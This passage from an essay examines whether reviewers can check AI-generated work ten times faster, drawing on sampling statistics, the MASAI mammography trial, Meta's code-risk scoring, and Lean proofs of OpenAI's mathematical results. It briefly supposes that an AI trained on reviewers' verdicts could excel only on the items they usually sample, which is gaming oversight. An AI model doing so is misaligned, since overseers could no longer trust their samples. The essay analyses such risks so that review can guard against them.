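If the sample contains any errors, somebody has to read the rest or send it back. This will happen often unless the AI system's error rate is far below the limit. A system that gets one item in 200 wrong meets a 1% limit, but 78% of its samples of 300 will contain at least one error. A system that gets one in 1,000 wrong will still have errors in 26% of its samples. The firm could accept one error in the sample, but the limit it can claim then rises to about 1.6%.

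### Where sampling fails

If one item among 10,000 contains a disastrous flaw, a sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including it. For a 95% chance, the reviewer would have to read 9,500 items. Sampling therefore suits work in which many small errors add up, such as product descriptions for an online shop, but is nearly useless for catching a single serious security hole.

The rule of three also assumes that the reviewer notices every fault in the sample. If she misses a share m of them, the limit becomes 3/(n(1 − m)). A reviewer who misses half, as Paulk's students roughly did, can only claim an error rate below 2% after finding no faults in 300 items, and needs 600 to claim 1%. Sampling still provides half the gain if the firm has a good estimate of her miss rate, for example from seeded faults. She may also miss more in a sample from a good system, because of the low-prevalence effect. But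 she can spend much longer on each of 300 items than on each of 3,000.

Mixed batches are a bigger problem. Suppose 100 of 10,000 changes affect a company's payment system. A random sample of 300 will contain about three of them, and if those three are sound, the error rate among payment changes could still be as high as 63%. The firm can sample each kind of change separately, but then it needs about 300 clean items for each large group. For a small group the saving mostly disappears, because a reviewer would have to read 78 of the 100 payment changes and find no faults to be 95% confident that no more than one is faulty.

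The sample must also be unpredictable. If an engineer knows that his manager checks only Friday's changes, he can save his careful work for Fridays. An AI system trained on reviewers' verdicts could become good at the kinds of item they usually pick and stay bad at the rest. A firm can avoid this by drawing the sample at random after the work is finished. It also needs a new sample whenever it changes the AI model or the kind of task, because an error-free sample of the old work is weak evidence about the new work.

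### Triage in breast screening

Reviewers use sampling to estimate how many faults there are, and triage to find them. In triage, a person or a program gives each item a risk score, and reviewers spend most of their time on the items with high scores. How much review time triage saves depends on how many of the faults are in the items that people read.

Breast screening provides the best test. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard double reading or AI-supported reading, in which a system scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The system also marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or more.

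*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports 61,248 readings in the AI group, 44.2% fewer than the 109,692 in the other group. Each reading in the AI group therefore covered about 1.8 times as many women. Radiologists also found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, compared with 5.0 in the other.

To count missed cancers, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues tracked interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* reports 1.55 of these per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. The ratio is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, so the true rate could be up to 18% higher with AI. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%. Screening caught 80.5% of the cancers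 in the AI group and 73.8% in the other, and it correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both.

This is strong evidence that triage can save work without more misses, but the saving is far from tenfold. A radiologist read every scan, so the gain could not have been much more than twofold. Some of the extra cancers may have been found because of the marks on the scans rather than triage. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, counted readings but did not measure time. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) notes that the trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm). He also reviews smaller studies in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI was wrong or missed a cancer.

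The earlier analysis gives some idea of what a bolder rule might achieve. Of the 39,996 scans in the AI group, 30,464 scored 1 to 7, and these included only six of the 244 cancers that radiologists found. If nobody had read those scans, the rest would have needed about 12,700 readings, compared with about 83,000 for standard double reading. Each radiologist could have covered about six times as many scans, but the programme would have missed those six cancers, or 2.5% of the 244. If nobody had read any scan that scored below 10, each radiologist could have covered about thirteen times as many, but the programme would have missed 36 of the cancers, or 15%.

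These estimates are probably optimistic. The radiologists could see the scores, so they may have looked less carefully at scans with low ones. The estimates also leave out cancers that the radiologists missed. In a retrospective study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, the version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of cancers found at screening but only 45.0% of interval cancers. For a newer version, the figures were 93.5% and 44.5%. Some interval cancers may have been invisible at screening, but testing a risk score only against the faults that reviewers find will probably still overstate how well it works.

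### Knowing when to stop

In a lawsuit, a company may have to hand over every relevant document in a collection of a million. Lawyers label some documents as relevant or irrelevant, and software uses the labels to rank the rest. The lawyers then read from the top, and their new labels improve the ranking. They aim for high recall, which means finding a large share of the relevant documents. But they don't know how many are left, so it is hard to know when to stop.

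When the lawyers need a statistical guarantee, they usually estimate recall from a random sample. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), the sample has to include roughly 385 relevant documents to estimate a percentage to within five points. If 1% of the collection is relevant, finding that many means reading about 38,500 documents. In a collection of a million, that is less than 4% of the documents, and a tenfold saving is still possible if the ranking is good. In a collection of 50,000, it is more than three-quarters of them.

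A smaller sample can be badly misleading. Suppose lawyers read the top 100,000 of a million documents, find 10,000 relevant ones, and then check 300 of the unread documents without finding any more. By the rule of three, up to 1% of the 900,000 unread documents, or 9,000, could still be relevant. Recall could therefore be as low as 53%.

Lewis, Yang and Frieder write in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) that most rules for when to stop reviewing have no valid statistical guarantee, which has discouraged lawyers from using the method in some settings. They propose sampling-based rules that do have one. They also find that a larger sample usually lowers the total cost, because a precise estimate lets lawyers stop near their target instead of reading far past it. All these methods count as misses only documents that some lawyer would have called relevant, so they don't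 count errors of judgement that all the lawyers share.

Scientists use the same kind of ranking for systematic reviews, which try to collect every study on a question and can involve screening thousands of abstracts. In *Performance of active learning models for screening prioritization in systematic reviews*, Ferdinands, Schram and colleagues (2023) simulated ranking on six finished reviews, using the original researchers' decisions as the right answers. Ranking reduced the screening needed to find 95% of the relevant studies by 63.9 to 91.7%, or roughly three- to twelvefold, depending on the review and the ranking method. Screening only the top-ranked tenth of the abstracts would have found between 53.6% and 99.8% of the relevant studies.

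That range is too wide to promise a tenfold saving on a new review. In the simulations, the researchers knew when they had reached 95%, but a person screening new abstracts doesn't. *Don't Stop Me Now, `Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening* tested 15 stopping methods on 81 data sets. Almost all of them either missed relevant records or gave up much of the possible saving, and the only one that reliably met its target tended to stop late. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* examined 96 reviews in which software had excluded records that nobody read, and 57 of them gave no stopping rule.

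*Prioritising references for systematic reviews with RobotAnalyst* reports that ranking cut the work by about 90%, a tenfold saving, in two reviews, one with more than 800,000 references and the other with a million. The researchers estimated recall from random samples. In a much smaller meta-analysis, *APOE genotype and the effect of statins on lipid outcomes*, people had selected 242 of about 4,350 abstracts, and the software's top 242 included only 71 of these. That is still about five times as many as chance would give.

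According to *Evaluation of semi-automated record screening methods for systematic reviews*, the human decisions used as the standard probably contain errors too, because people get tired and include too many records. Some of the records that the software "missed" may not have been relevant.

### Risk scores for code

Engineers at Meta have built a similar score for changes to its code. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) tested several versions on past changes, some of which had caused severe incidents for users. The table uses the paper's best language model and assumes that every change takes equally long to read.

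| Share of changes that people read | Changes covered per change read | Share of severe incidents that come from changes they read | Share from changes nobody reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 50% | 2 | 89% | 11% |
| Riskiest 10% | 10 | 42% | 58% |
| Riskiest 5% | 20 | 26% | 74% |

At the tenfold level, more than half of the severe incidents come from changes that nobody reads. The mammography score did much better, since the 7% of MASAI scans with the top score contained 85% of the cancers that radiologists found. One likely reason is that tumours resemble each other more than software faults do. The mammography system's developers could also train it on more than 10,000 confirmed cancers, while a software company can train its score only on the faults it has traced.

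The gain from reading the riskiest tenth is probably smaller than the table suggests. Meta's engineers normally review code before release, so they had presumably already reviewed and approved most of the changes that caused these incidents. A high risk score would help only if it made them review more carefully. Risky changes also tend to be long. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) cites earlier research in which size and complexity were the strongest predictors of faults, so the riskiest tenth of changes may take much more than a tenth of the reading time.

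Reviewers can also use a score to decide which parts of a change to read. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026) used a model to highlight the two riskiest blocks in changes that had caused outages at Meta. These blocks made up 26% of the changed lines on average and contained 54% of the lines that experts blamed for the outage. That is only about twice as many as highlighting the same number of lines at random would catch, and a reviewer may need to read the other lines anyway to understand the highlighted ones.

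### Letting low-risk changes through

Meta has also tried risk-based review on AI-written code in daily use. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that can approve a change without a person reading it. Fixed rules first exclude sensitive code. The change must then have a low enough risk score, and a language model must review it and give a confidence rating of at least 8 out of 10 that everything in it is safe. The usual risk limit for changes written by people is the safest 5%, but AI-written changes from trusted sources qualify if they are among the safest 50%.

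RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. Engineers reverted the changes it reviewed a third as often as other changes, and these changes caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. The engineers also loosened the risk limit from the safest 25% to the safest 50% and saw no sign of harm, though they did not run a statistical test on this. The median time that changes spent in review was 35% lower than for changes reviewed by people. (The paper also reports that the total time to close a change fell by "over 330%", which is impossible for a reduction.)

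These results show that RADAR can pick out safe changes, but not that skipping human review was harmless, because low-risk changes would presumably have caused fewer incidents even with human review. Meta could test this by sending a random half of the eligible changes to human reviewers and comparing the two halves. A footnote seems to mean that experts examined the incidents and concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. If so, human review of these changes may have added little protection against incidents, though it might still have caught faults that never cause one.

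RADAR also relies on many of the changes being alike. Much of the AI-written code comes from standard tasks, such as deleting unused code, and each task must go 60 days without causing an incident before its changes can skip human review. That record works much like a sample from a batch of similar items. A one-off request, such as asking an AI system to redesign the payment system, has no such record.

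RADAR's first step sorts changes by who or what wrote them, which reviewers may not want. In the survey *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), respondents preferred to judge AI-written pull requests on evidence, scope, risk and whether somebody takes responsibility for them. The survey did not test whether sorting by these criteria catches more faults.

Even if RADAR handled half of all changes, each reviewer would cover only twice as much output. To reach ten times as much, Meta would have to let 90% of changes through unread. Adams and colleagues give an example of what the risk score is designed to do, which is to catch 60% of incident-causing changes by flagging the riskiest 10% of all changes. That is better than the 42% caught in the earlier test, but 40% of the incident-causing changes would still go unread.

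### Checking reports by sample

Reports are harder to triage than code because a false claim in a report doesn't crash anything. The reader may make a bad decision and never learn why, so a firm can't easily collect past errors to train a risk score. It can find some by thoroughly checking a random sample of claims. Checking 300 claims at five minutes each takes 25 hours. If a firm produces 1,000 similar reports with 200 claims each, finding no errors in that sample would put the error rate among all 200,000 claims below about 1%.

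A client who has bought one of those reports learns much less from this result. It is consistent with an average of two false claims per report, but hers could have twenty. If a reviewer checks 20 of the 200 claims in her report and finds no errors, the reviewer can be 95% confident only that no more than 26 of the 200 are false. To lower that limit to two, the reviewer has to check 126 claims and find no errors, which takes ten and a half hours, compared with nearly seventeen for all 200.

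## Can software tools and AI reviewers make checking ten times faster?

The reviewer spends most of those seventeen hours getting hold of sources and finding the passages she needs to judge. Suppose finding a passage takes four minutes and judging whether it supports the claim takes one. If a new tool makes the finding ten times faster, each claim takes 1.4 minutes and all 200 take 4 hours 40 minutes. The whole review is only 3.6 times faster, because judging still takes a minute per claim.

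The computer designer Gene Amdahl made a similar point in 1967 about computers that divide work among several processors. If a share f of a job becomes s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, then:

overall gain = 1 / (1 − f + f/s)

| Share of review time the tool affects | Gain if that share becomes ten times faster | Gain if that share takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
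| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |

To make review ten times faster, tools have to cut total human time by at least 90%, and that total includes any time people spend on the tool's output. In the example, this leaves the reviewer 30 seconds per claim. If she needs all 30 seconds to confirm that the tool found the right passage, she has no time left to judge the claim.

### Questions a machine can settle

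A tool saves the most time when nobody has to check its answer. A compiler, which turns source code into a program that can run, will reject code that passes a customer's name to a function that needs a price, so no reviewer has to look for that mistake. An automated test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. Static analysis examines code without running it, for instance to find places where a program opens a file and never closes it. (Static analysers also raise false alarms, and somebody has to look at those.)

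Tests check only what someone thought to check. In the earlier refund example, a test can show that a customer whose parcel is lost gets her money back, but the tests won't show that she can claim twice unless one of them checks for it. If an AI system writes both the code and the tests, it may build the same misunderstanding of the refund policy into both, so the reviewer has to read the tests too.

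In *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely describes growing interest in verifying code instead of reviewing it. He asks how much testing would be thorough, and how anyone would confirm that new tests exercise the program properly. People still have to decide what a program should do, which is a large part of review.

### What Lean leaves for people to read

Proof checkers can verify much more than tests can, because a proof covers every case the theorem mentions rather than a few inputs. In Lean, an author writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from earlier ones. The kernel applies the same rules whether a professor or a language model wrote the proof.

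A reader still has to check that the theorem is the one the author meant to prove. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, 2 − 3 equals 0, because there are no negative numbers. An author who forgets this can prove something quite different. The reader also has to check the definitions. OpenAI's nine-line statement about the Riemann zeta function is easy to check partly because, as Leech and colleagues note, it uses the definition in Mathlib, the library that Lean users share. A theorem that relied on fifty new definitions would take much longer to check.

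Finally, the reader has to know what the proof assumes. Lean lets an author add axioms, or mark a gap with the word "sorry" and fill it in later. One of OpenAI's October papers takes 62 pages to answer a famous question about equations with fractional solutions, but it depends on two other new results that nobody had confirmed. A Lean proof that assumed both results could pass every check, but it would not establish the answer if either result was false.

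Experienced people get formal statements wrong. Reservoir's *Formal Conjectures* describes a project that collects Lean versions of unsolved problems and relies on careful human review to catch incorrect ones. Its organisers also plan to use AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, to help find these errors. If a program quickly proves something that mathematicians have failed to prove for decades, the formal version probably doesn't match the original problem.

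OpenAI's Yang–Mills result has caused a dispute of this kind. The committee of physicists has now released both the Lean code and the 1,147 pages it had been holding back. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post, argues that the code proves the theory's existence only in a weak sense, which the official description of the prize problem specifically excludes. The post is openly hostile to OpenAI, but an expert can check this point by comparing the statement proved in the code with the problem description. If the criticism is right, OpenAI has not solved that part of the problem, even if every step of the proof is valid.

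The same critic writes in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the physicists' assessments mainly check whether the Lean code matches the written claims. That is the right thing for people to check once the kernel has checked the proof. But this comparison still took experts, who also have to judge whether the claims answer the question physicists were asking.

### The OpenAI manuscripts with and without formal proofs

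In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results that had all been checked in Lean. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, people prepared the manuscripts with help from the model that had found the results, and the model then formalised each argument. The ten results filled 249 pages, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. A mathematician who only wants to know whether the theorems are true can read about ten statements and their definitions, and skip most of those pages.

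More than half of the main results in the October release, however, had no complete Lean proof. Those are the results that worry Andrew Sutherland, Infobae reports. OpenAI itself warned that some of them could have problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

A sign error led OpenAI to withdraw three papers. The kernel would catch this kind of error in any argument it checked. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit at OpenAI with finding the error, while Infobae credits outside experts.

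Amdahl's law applies to the release as a whole. Suppose that all the results would take mathematicians equally long to check, and that a Lean proof cuts that time to nothing. With 42% of the results proved in Lean, checking the whole collection would take 58% as long as before, making it only 1.7 times faster. Checking would be ten times faster only if at least 90% of the results had formal proofs.

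Software tools may well make checking ten times faster. OpenAI promised in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* to add formal proofs as it obtains them, and writing them takes computer time rather than reviewers' time. OpenAI said its model took about 88 hours to find a solution for its Navier–Stokes result and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. The slow part could then become reading the formal statements to check that they match the original problems. Leech and colleagues wrote on October 10 that nobody had yet confirmed that they did.

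Mathematicians read papers for more than correctness. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of the manuscripts in his field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Even the list of abstracts runs to about 40 pages. If judging importance, credit to earlier work and clarity takes a fifth of a referee's time, perfect proof checking can make refereeing at most five times faster.

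### A correct proof beside a wrong paper

Lean's check covers the Lean proof, which may differ from the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a simple example. They take this function:

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

The function p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is −1 or more. Researchers wrote a deliberately wrong proof of this, which factorises the function as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and claims that both factors are non-negative. The factorisation is wrong because the product is −1 when x is 0, while p(0) is 1. The researchers asked GPT-6 Astra to translate this proof into Lean. The chatbot worked out the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid Lean proof. The theorem passed the check even though the written proof was still wrong.

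Hansen's team found a more technical mismatch in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper. One lemma in the paper limits the size of a function using four more derivatives of the input than of the output, while the closest Lean version needs five, so the Lean version is weaker. Elsewhere, the two differ in both the bound and the argument for it. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI responded that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

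Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem. That problem is to decide whether any given program will ever stop, and no algorithm can solve it. Their result doesn't mean that nobody can translate a particular paper faithfully. In this case, though, Lean has checked only a weaker version of the lemma, so a mathematician who wants to use the paper's version can't rely on that check.

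Bastounis and colleagues also used GPT-6 Astra to help document the mismatch, asking it to compare the lemma with the code. In less than three and a half minutes, it gave the equation number, the page and the relevant lines, which a person could then compare. They had already told it which lemma worried them, so this doesn't show that it would have found the problem unprompted. This is still a good use of an AI reviewer, because checking its answer takes far less time than finding it.

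### When the machine only gives advice

Many AI critiques are harder to check. A mathematician writing in Information Age showed GPT-5.6 Sol some of OpenAI's October results, and the chatbot called at least one of them "a serious hallucination". Either the proof or the critique could be wrong. Finding out which would take an expert audit, and an AI reviewer is supposed to save that work.

Checking comments on code takes time as well. If an AI reviewer makes ten comments on a 100-line change and each takes three minutes to check, the engineer spends half an hour on them. At the traditional rate of 200 lines an hour, she could read the whole change in that time.

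In 2024, OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to find bugs in code that ChatGPT had written. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer bugs that didn't exist, so they helped mainly by removing false alarms. That improves the review but doesn't make it ten times faster.

In the same year, Khan and colleagues tested debate by asking people questions about a story they couldn't read, while two language models with access to it argued for different answers. People chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. This is encouraging for work that reviewers can't examine themselves, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary review, where they can read the material and want to finish sooner.

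Two more recent experiments tested practical tools, and neither comes close to showing a tenfold gain at an unchanged miss rate. *ExCritique* (2026) describes a visual tool for judging AI-written explanations in bulk. In a controlled study, people using it seemed to find more faulty explanations than people using a simpler tool, even in a short, timed task. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), people with AI help extracted information from clinical trial plans faster and more accurately than people without it. They were collecting facts rather than reviewing someone's work, but reviewers do a similar job when they look for the passage that supports a claim.

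Academic reviewers have mixed opinions of AI critiques. AAAI, a large AI conference, tried AI reviews alongside human ones in its 2026 round. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that survey respondents preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, but judged them more likely to contain technical errors and overemphasize minor issues. About 49% agreed that the AI review had missed points a human reviewer would probably have caught, and 14% disagreed. The survey measured opinions and didn't count known errors, so it doesn't show which kind of review misses more.

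### Trusting the adviser too much

Automation bias can lead a reviewer to accept a tool's bad advice or to stop looking for anything the tool hasn't flagged.

Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of bad advice in a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could see ChatGPT's recommendations. Half the doctors got sound recommendations throughout and scored 85% on average. The other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases and scored 73% on average, so their training evidently didn't fully protect them from bad advice. Every doctor had AI advice, so the trial doesn't show whether they would have done better with none.

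Reviewers who stop looking are harder to study, because there is no record of what they didn't look for. Gergely has heard from many developers that colleagues just approve a change when the AI review has no real comments. These are anecdotes, but they are consistent with the approvals without comments at the company that set its engineers an output target. A good AI reviewer also leaves fewer faults for the person to find, and people miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare.

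Advice can also make reviewers less independent of one another. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes an exercise with a paper submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The original reviewers had rated it 3, 6, 6 and 8, while four people who worked from the same AI critique rated it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The critique may have pulled their ratings together, but with only one paper and four people, the narrower spread could be due to chance.

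### Why a second AI may miss the same errors

A manager might let AI systems do most of the checking and have a person look afterwards. The earlier formula for two readers can be adapted to a pair who catch different shares of the faults. If the AI reviewer catches a share p, the person catches a share q, and ρ is again the correlation between their misses, then:

share that both miss = (1 − p)(1 − q) + ρ√[p(1 − p)q(1 − q)]

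Suppose the AI reviewer catches 80% of errors and the person catches 60%. If their misses are independent, they catch 92% between them. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, they catch 82%, so the person adds 2 percentage points instead of 12.

Two AI systems may well be more likely to make the same mistakes than a person and an AI system, especially if they are copies of one model. Suppose a language model writing refund code for a shop reads "refund the delivery" as the delivery charge, when the shop meant the whole order. A second copy given the same instructions will quite possibly read them the same way and approve the code. A model from another company, or one that also gets the shop's written policy, has a better chance of noticing the mistake.

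Lean avoids much of this problem because its kernel checks proofs without relying on the model. But if the same model writes both a paper and its formal statement, both can contain the same misreading of the problem. People, or at least a different system, therefore need to check the formal statement most carefully.

### What developers at a large software company report

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) examines how reviewers cope when these tools are widely used. The researchers interviewed 24 developers, most with very heavy review loads, and surveyed 2,590 in July and August 2026. They describe the setting only as a large multinational software company, but three of the four authors work at Microsoft and the paper refers to "our company". Of those surveyed, 82% had used AI for review and only 1% had no experience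 of it.

Of the 322 people who answered the question, 71% agreed that their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. In addition, 56% said they now put more effort into verifying that a change addresses the right problem. The shift is roughly what we would expect from Amdahl's law, because as tools take over the low-level checks, more of the remaining work is what tools don't do well. Some of the shift may be less welcome, since interviewees also said they reviewed at a high level because they had no time for the details.

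About 78% of respondents said AI had made their reviews better and 4% said worse, while 68% said it had made them faster and 11% said slower. But 56% also said that keeping up with the volume of reviews had become harder, against 22% who said it had become easier. Newman and colleagues compared four measures of how much people used or encountered AI review with how hard they found it to keep up. None of the four measures was associated with less difficulty, and people who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty.

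This doesn't mean that AI review makes the problem worse, because overloaded people have the most reason to try it, and interviewees described doing so. Everyone's reviews may also have become faster while the number of changes grew faster still. People may also misjudge their own speed. In a 2025 trial by the research organisation METR, experienced programmers thought the AI tools of the time had made them about 20% faster, when the tools had made them 19% slower.

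Of the developers, 54% said the AI reviewers' comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 46% worried at least as often that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI. One interviewee described wrong but plausible comments that led code authors to change good code and introduce problems. The study found popular remedies for inaccurate or long-winded comments, but none for overreliance.

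The survey also asked which other changes to the way people work had helped most:

| Strategy | Had used it or seen it used | Put it among their two most helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| Authors explain what they intended and decided | 36% | 26% |
| The team writes down unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
| Managers encourage or reward review | 27% | 16% |
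| Authors finish a change before asking for review | 41% | 15% |
| The organisation assigns more people or hours | 31% | 11% |
| Training, or sessions to share knowledge and tools | 12% | 10% |

The ranking partly reflects how common each strategy is. Few people had encountered training, so it may be more useful than its low rank suggests.

The survey has other weaknesses. Only 9% of the people invited gave usable answers, or 6% excluding those who stopped partway, and those who replied may have been unusually frustrated or unusually keen on AI. Newman and colleagues acknowledge that a strategy people call helpful hasn't been shown to work. Nobody counted the faults reviewers missed, so a strategy that made reviewing more pleasant could rank above one that made it more accurate.

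The two most popular strategies move work from reviewers to authors, which can save time overall. If an author spends ten minutes explaining a change and saves each of two reviewers twenty, the team gains half an hour. But the author has to understand the change, and 49% of respondents said authors are now more often unable to explain or justify one, while 26% said less often. An author who can't explain a change can ask an AI system to do it, but then the reviewer must check the explanation too.

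## Can practice make reviewers ten times faster?

Few of the developers in Newman and colleagues' survey had come across training for review, so practice might be an untapped way to make reviewers faster. Speed reading doesn't help, but reviewers spend most of their time judging whether the material is right, and experts in some fields make that sort of judgement very quickly.

### Chessboards and chicks

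In 1973 the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess players positions from real games for five seconds each and asked them to rebuild the board from memory. A master placed about 16 pieces correctly, a good amateur about eight and a beginner about four. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, the master lost his advantage.

Their explanation was chunking. A master sees a familiar group of pieces, such as a castled king behind its pawns, as a single unit. The master can still hold only a few units in working memory, but each contains more. Similarly, an experienced engineer can recognise ten lines of code as a loop that retries a failed network request, without working through each line.

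Chunking greatly improves memory, but a chess master who has to find a good move in a difficult position may still think for twenty minutes. Chunking could also hide a fault if the engineer recognises the loop but doesn't notice that one of its ten lines is unusual.

People who sort day-old chicks by sex come closer to what a manager of reviewers would want. Egg producers need to remove the males early, and the visible difference is a bump about the size of a pinhead. Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, interviewed five professionals, who said that at their best they sorted an average of 960 chicks an hour with 99.4% accuracy. They had needed about 2.4 months to reach 95% accuracy and two to six years to reach their peak, when they made about one-eighth as many errors. These are the sorters' own estimates, but hatcheries kept careful records because pay depended on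 them. One hatchery paid a cent for each chick sorted correctly and charged 35 cents for each mistake, so anyone less than about 97% accurate would have owed it money.

Biederman and Shiffrar also asked novices to judge the sex of chicks in 18 pictures. The novices got 60.5% right. Some of them then spent about a minute reading a sheet that explained where to look and which shapes to look for, and they scored 84%. Those who took the test twice without the sheet did not improve. Professionals scored 72% on the same pictures.

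A minute of reading doesn't replace the experience gained over a career. The pictures showed unusually difficult chicks, and professionals normally handle a live bird and can press on the bump to see its shape better. But much of the skill seems to depend on one cue that somebody can describe. If code review has similar cues, a team might gain more by having its best reviewer write them down than by waiting for everyone else to discover them.

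The sorters also had advantages that code reviewers lack. They had one question to answer about each chick, about half the chicks were male, and an expert checked their answers during training. A code reviewer has many questions to answer about each change, rarely encounters a serious fault, and may never find out about the ones she missed.

### Half a second with a mammogram

Radiologists often say they sense that something is wrong with a scan before they find it. Karla Evans and several colleagues published a test of this in 2016. Evans had also led the earlier study that added cancer cases to radiologists' ordinary work. In the 2016 test, radiologists who saw a mammogram for half a second could tell abnormal scans from normal ones with a sensitivity (d′) of about 1, but they did no better than chance when asked where the abnormality was.

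With a neutral criterion, a radiologist with a d′ of 1 would flag 69% of the scans with cancer and 31% of those without. If five women in 1,000 have cancer, she would catch three or four of them and recall more than 300 healthy women. She could recall fewer healthy women by requiring a stronger impression, but she would then miss most of the cancers. In the Swedish screening trial, standard double reading caught 73.8% of cancers with a false-alarm rate of 1.5%. At that false-alarm rate, she would catch about 12%.

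First impressions are also inconsistent. In *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, 39 radiologists rated the same scans on two occasions, seeing each scan for half a second. Only 13 of them scored 0.6 or above for agreement with their own earlier ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.6 was the study's minimum standard for reliability. Agreement between different radiologists was 0.31.

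Part of the impression may come from something other than a tumour. Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer before any overt signs*, showed 23 radiologists mammograms of women who later developed cancer, and found that the radiologists could sense abnormality even in scans with no visible sign of cancer. *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists’ first impression* suggests that radiologists respond to the texture of the whole breast. The impression could help to identify women at higher risk, but it doesn't locate a tumour for a surgeon to remove.

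The ability comes from expertise. In *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, untrained people performed at chance even with unlimited viewing time. An experienced engineer may likewise get a bad feeling about a change within seconds. This could help her decide which changes to read closely, but she would still have to identify the problem before a colleague could fix it, and she couldn't approve the other changes just because they didn't give her a bad feeling.

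### When detection becomes automatic

Walter Schneider and Richard Shiffrin showed in 1977 that practice makes a search almost effortless only when the targets stay the same. People memorised up to four characters and then looked for any of them in rapid displays. With the same targets throughout, they eventually searched for four characters almost as quickly as for one. But when a character could be a target on one trial and something to ignore on the next, each extra character they had to look for kept slowing them down, however much they practised.

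Changing the rules after training left people worse off than if they had never trained. In one experiment, two sets of letters swapped roles after 2,100 trials. People then needed nearly 1,000 trials just to get back to their level as beginners.

A code reviewer can develop this kind of detection only for cues that nearly always indicate a fault, such as a password written into a program. Most cues indicate a fault only in some contexts. For example, a line that divides by a number without checking for zero is a fault if the number can be zero, but not if the program has already ruled that out. The reviewer therefore has to think about such a line each time it appears.

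AI-written code adds the problem that the model writing it keeps changing. Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, classified 86,726 errors that seven language models made in four programming languages. The types of error differed strongly between models and between languages, so a reviewer who had learned the typical errors of one model would have to learn new ones for another. All the models made some of the same errors, including undeclared variables, missing imports and mismatched types. But a compiler catches those, and about 61% of the samples failed to compile, so a reviewer would probably never have seen these shared errors.

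The models also often left out basic checks on input and memory. This is a more useful cue, because a program can run for months before anyone enters the input that breaks it. The study excluded programs that ran but gave the wrong answer, which are the ones reviewers most need to catch. It is also uncertain whether missing checks will remain a useful cue, because most of the models were small or old and the study did not compare successive versions of the same model. If a new model stops making a mistake that its predecessor often made, reviewers may still look for that mistake first, as Becker's students looked first for the targets they had seen most often.

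### The power law of practice

People get faster with practice in almost every task that psychologists have measured, but by less and less each time. The traditional formula is the power law of practice:

time = a × N^(−b)

Here a is the time a person takes on the first attempt, N is the number of attempts, and b measures how much practice helps. To become ten times faster, a person has to multiply N by 10^(1/b), which is about 2,150 if b is 0.3 and about 320 if b is 0.4.

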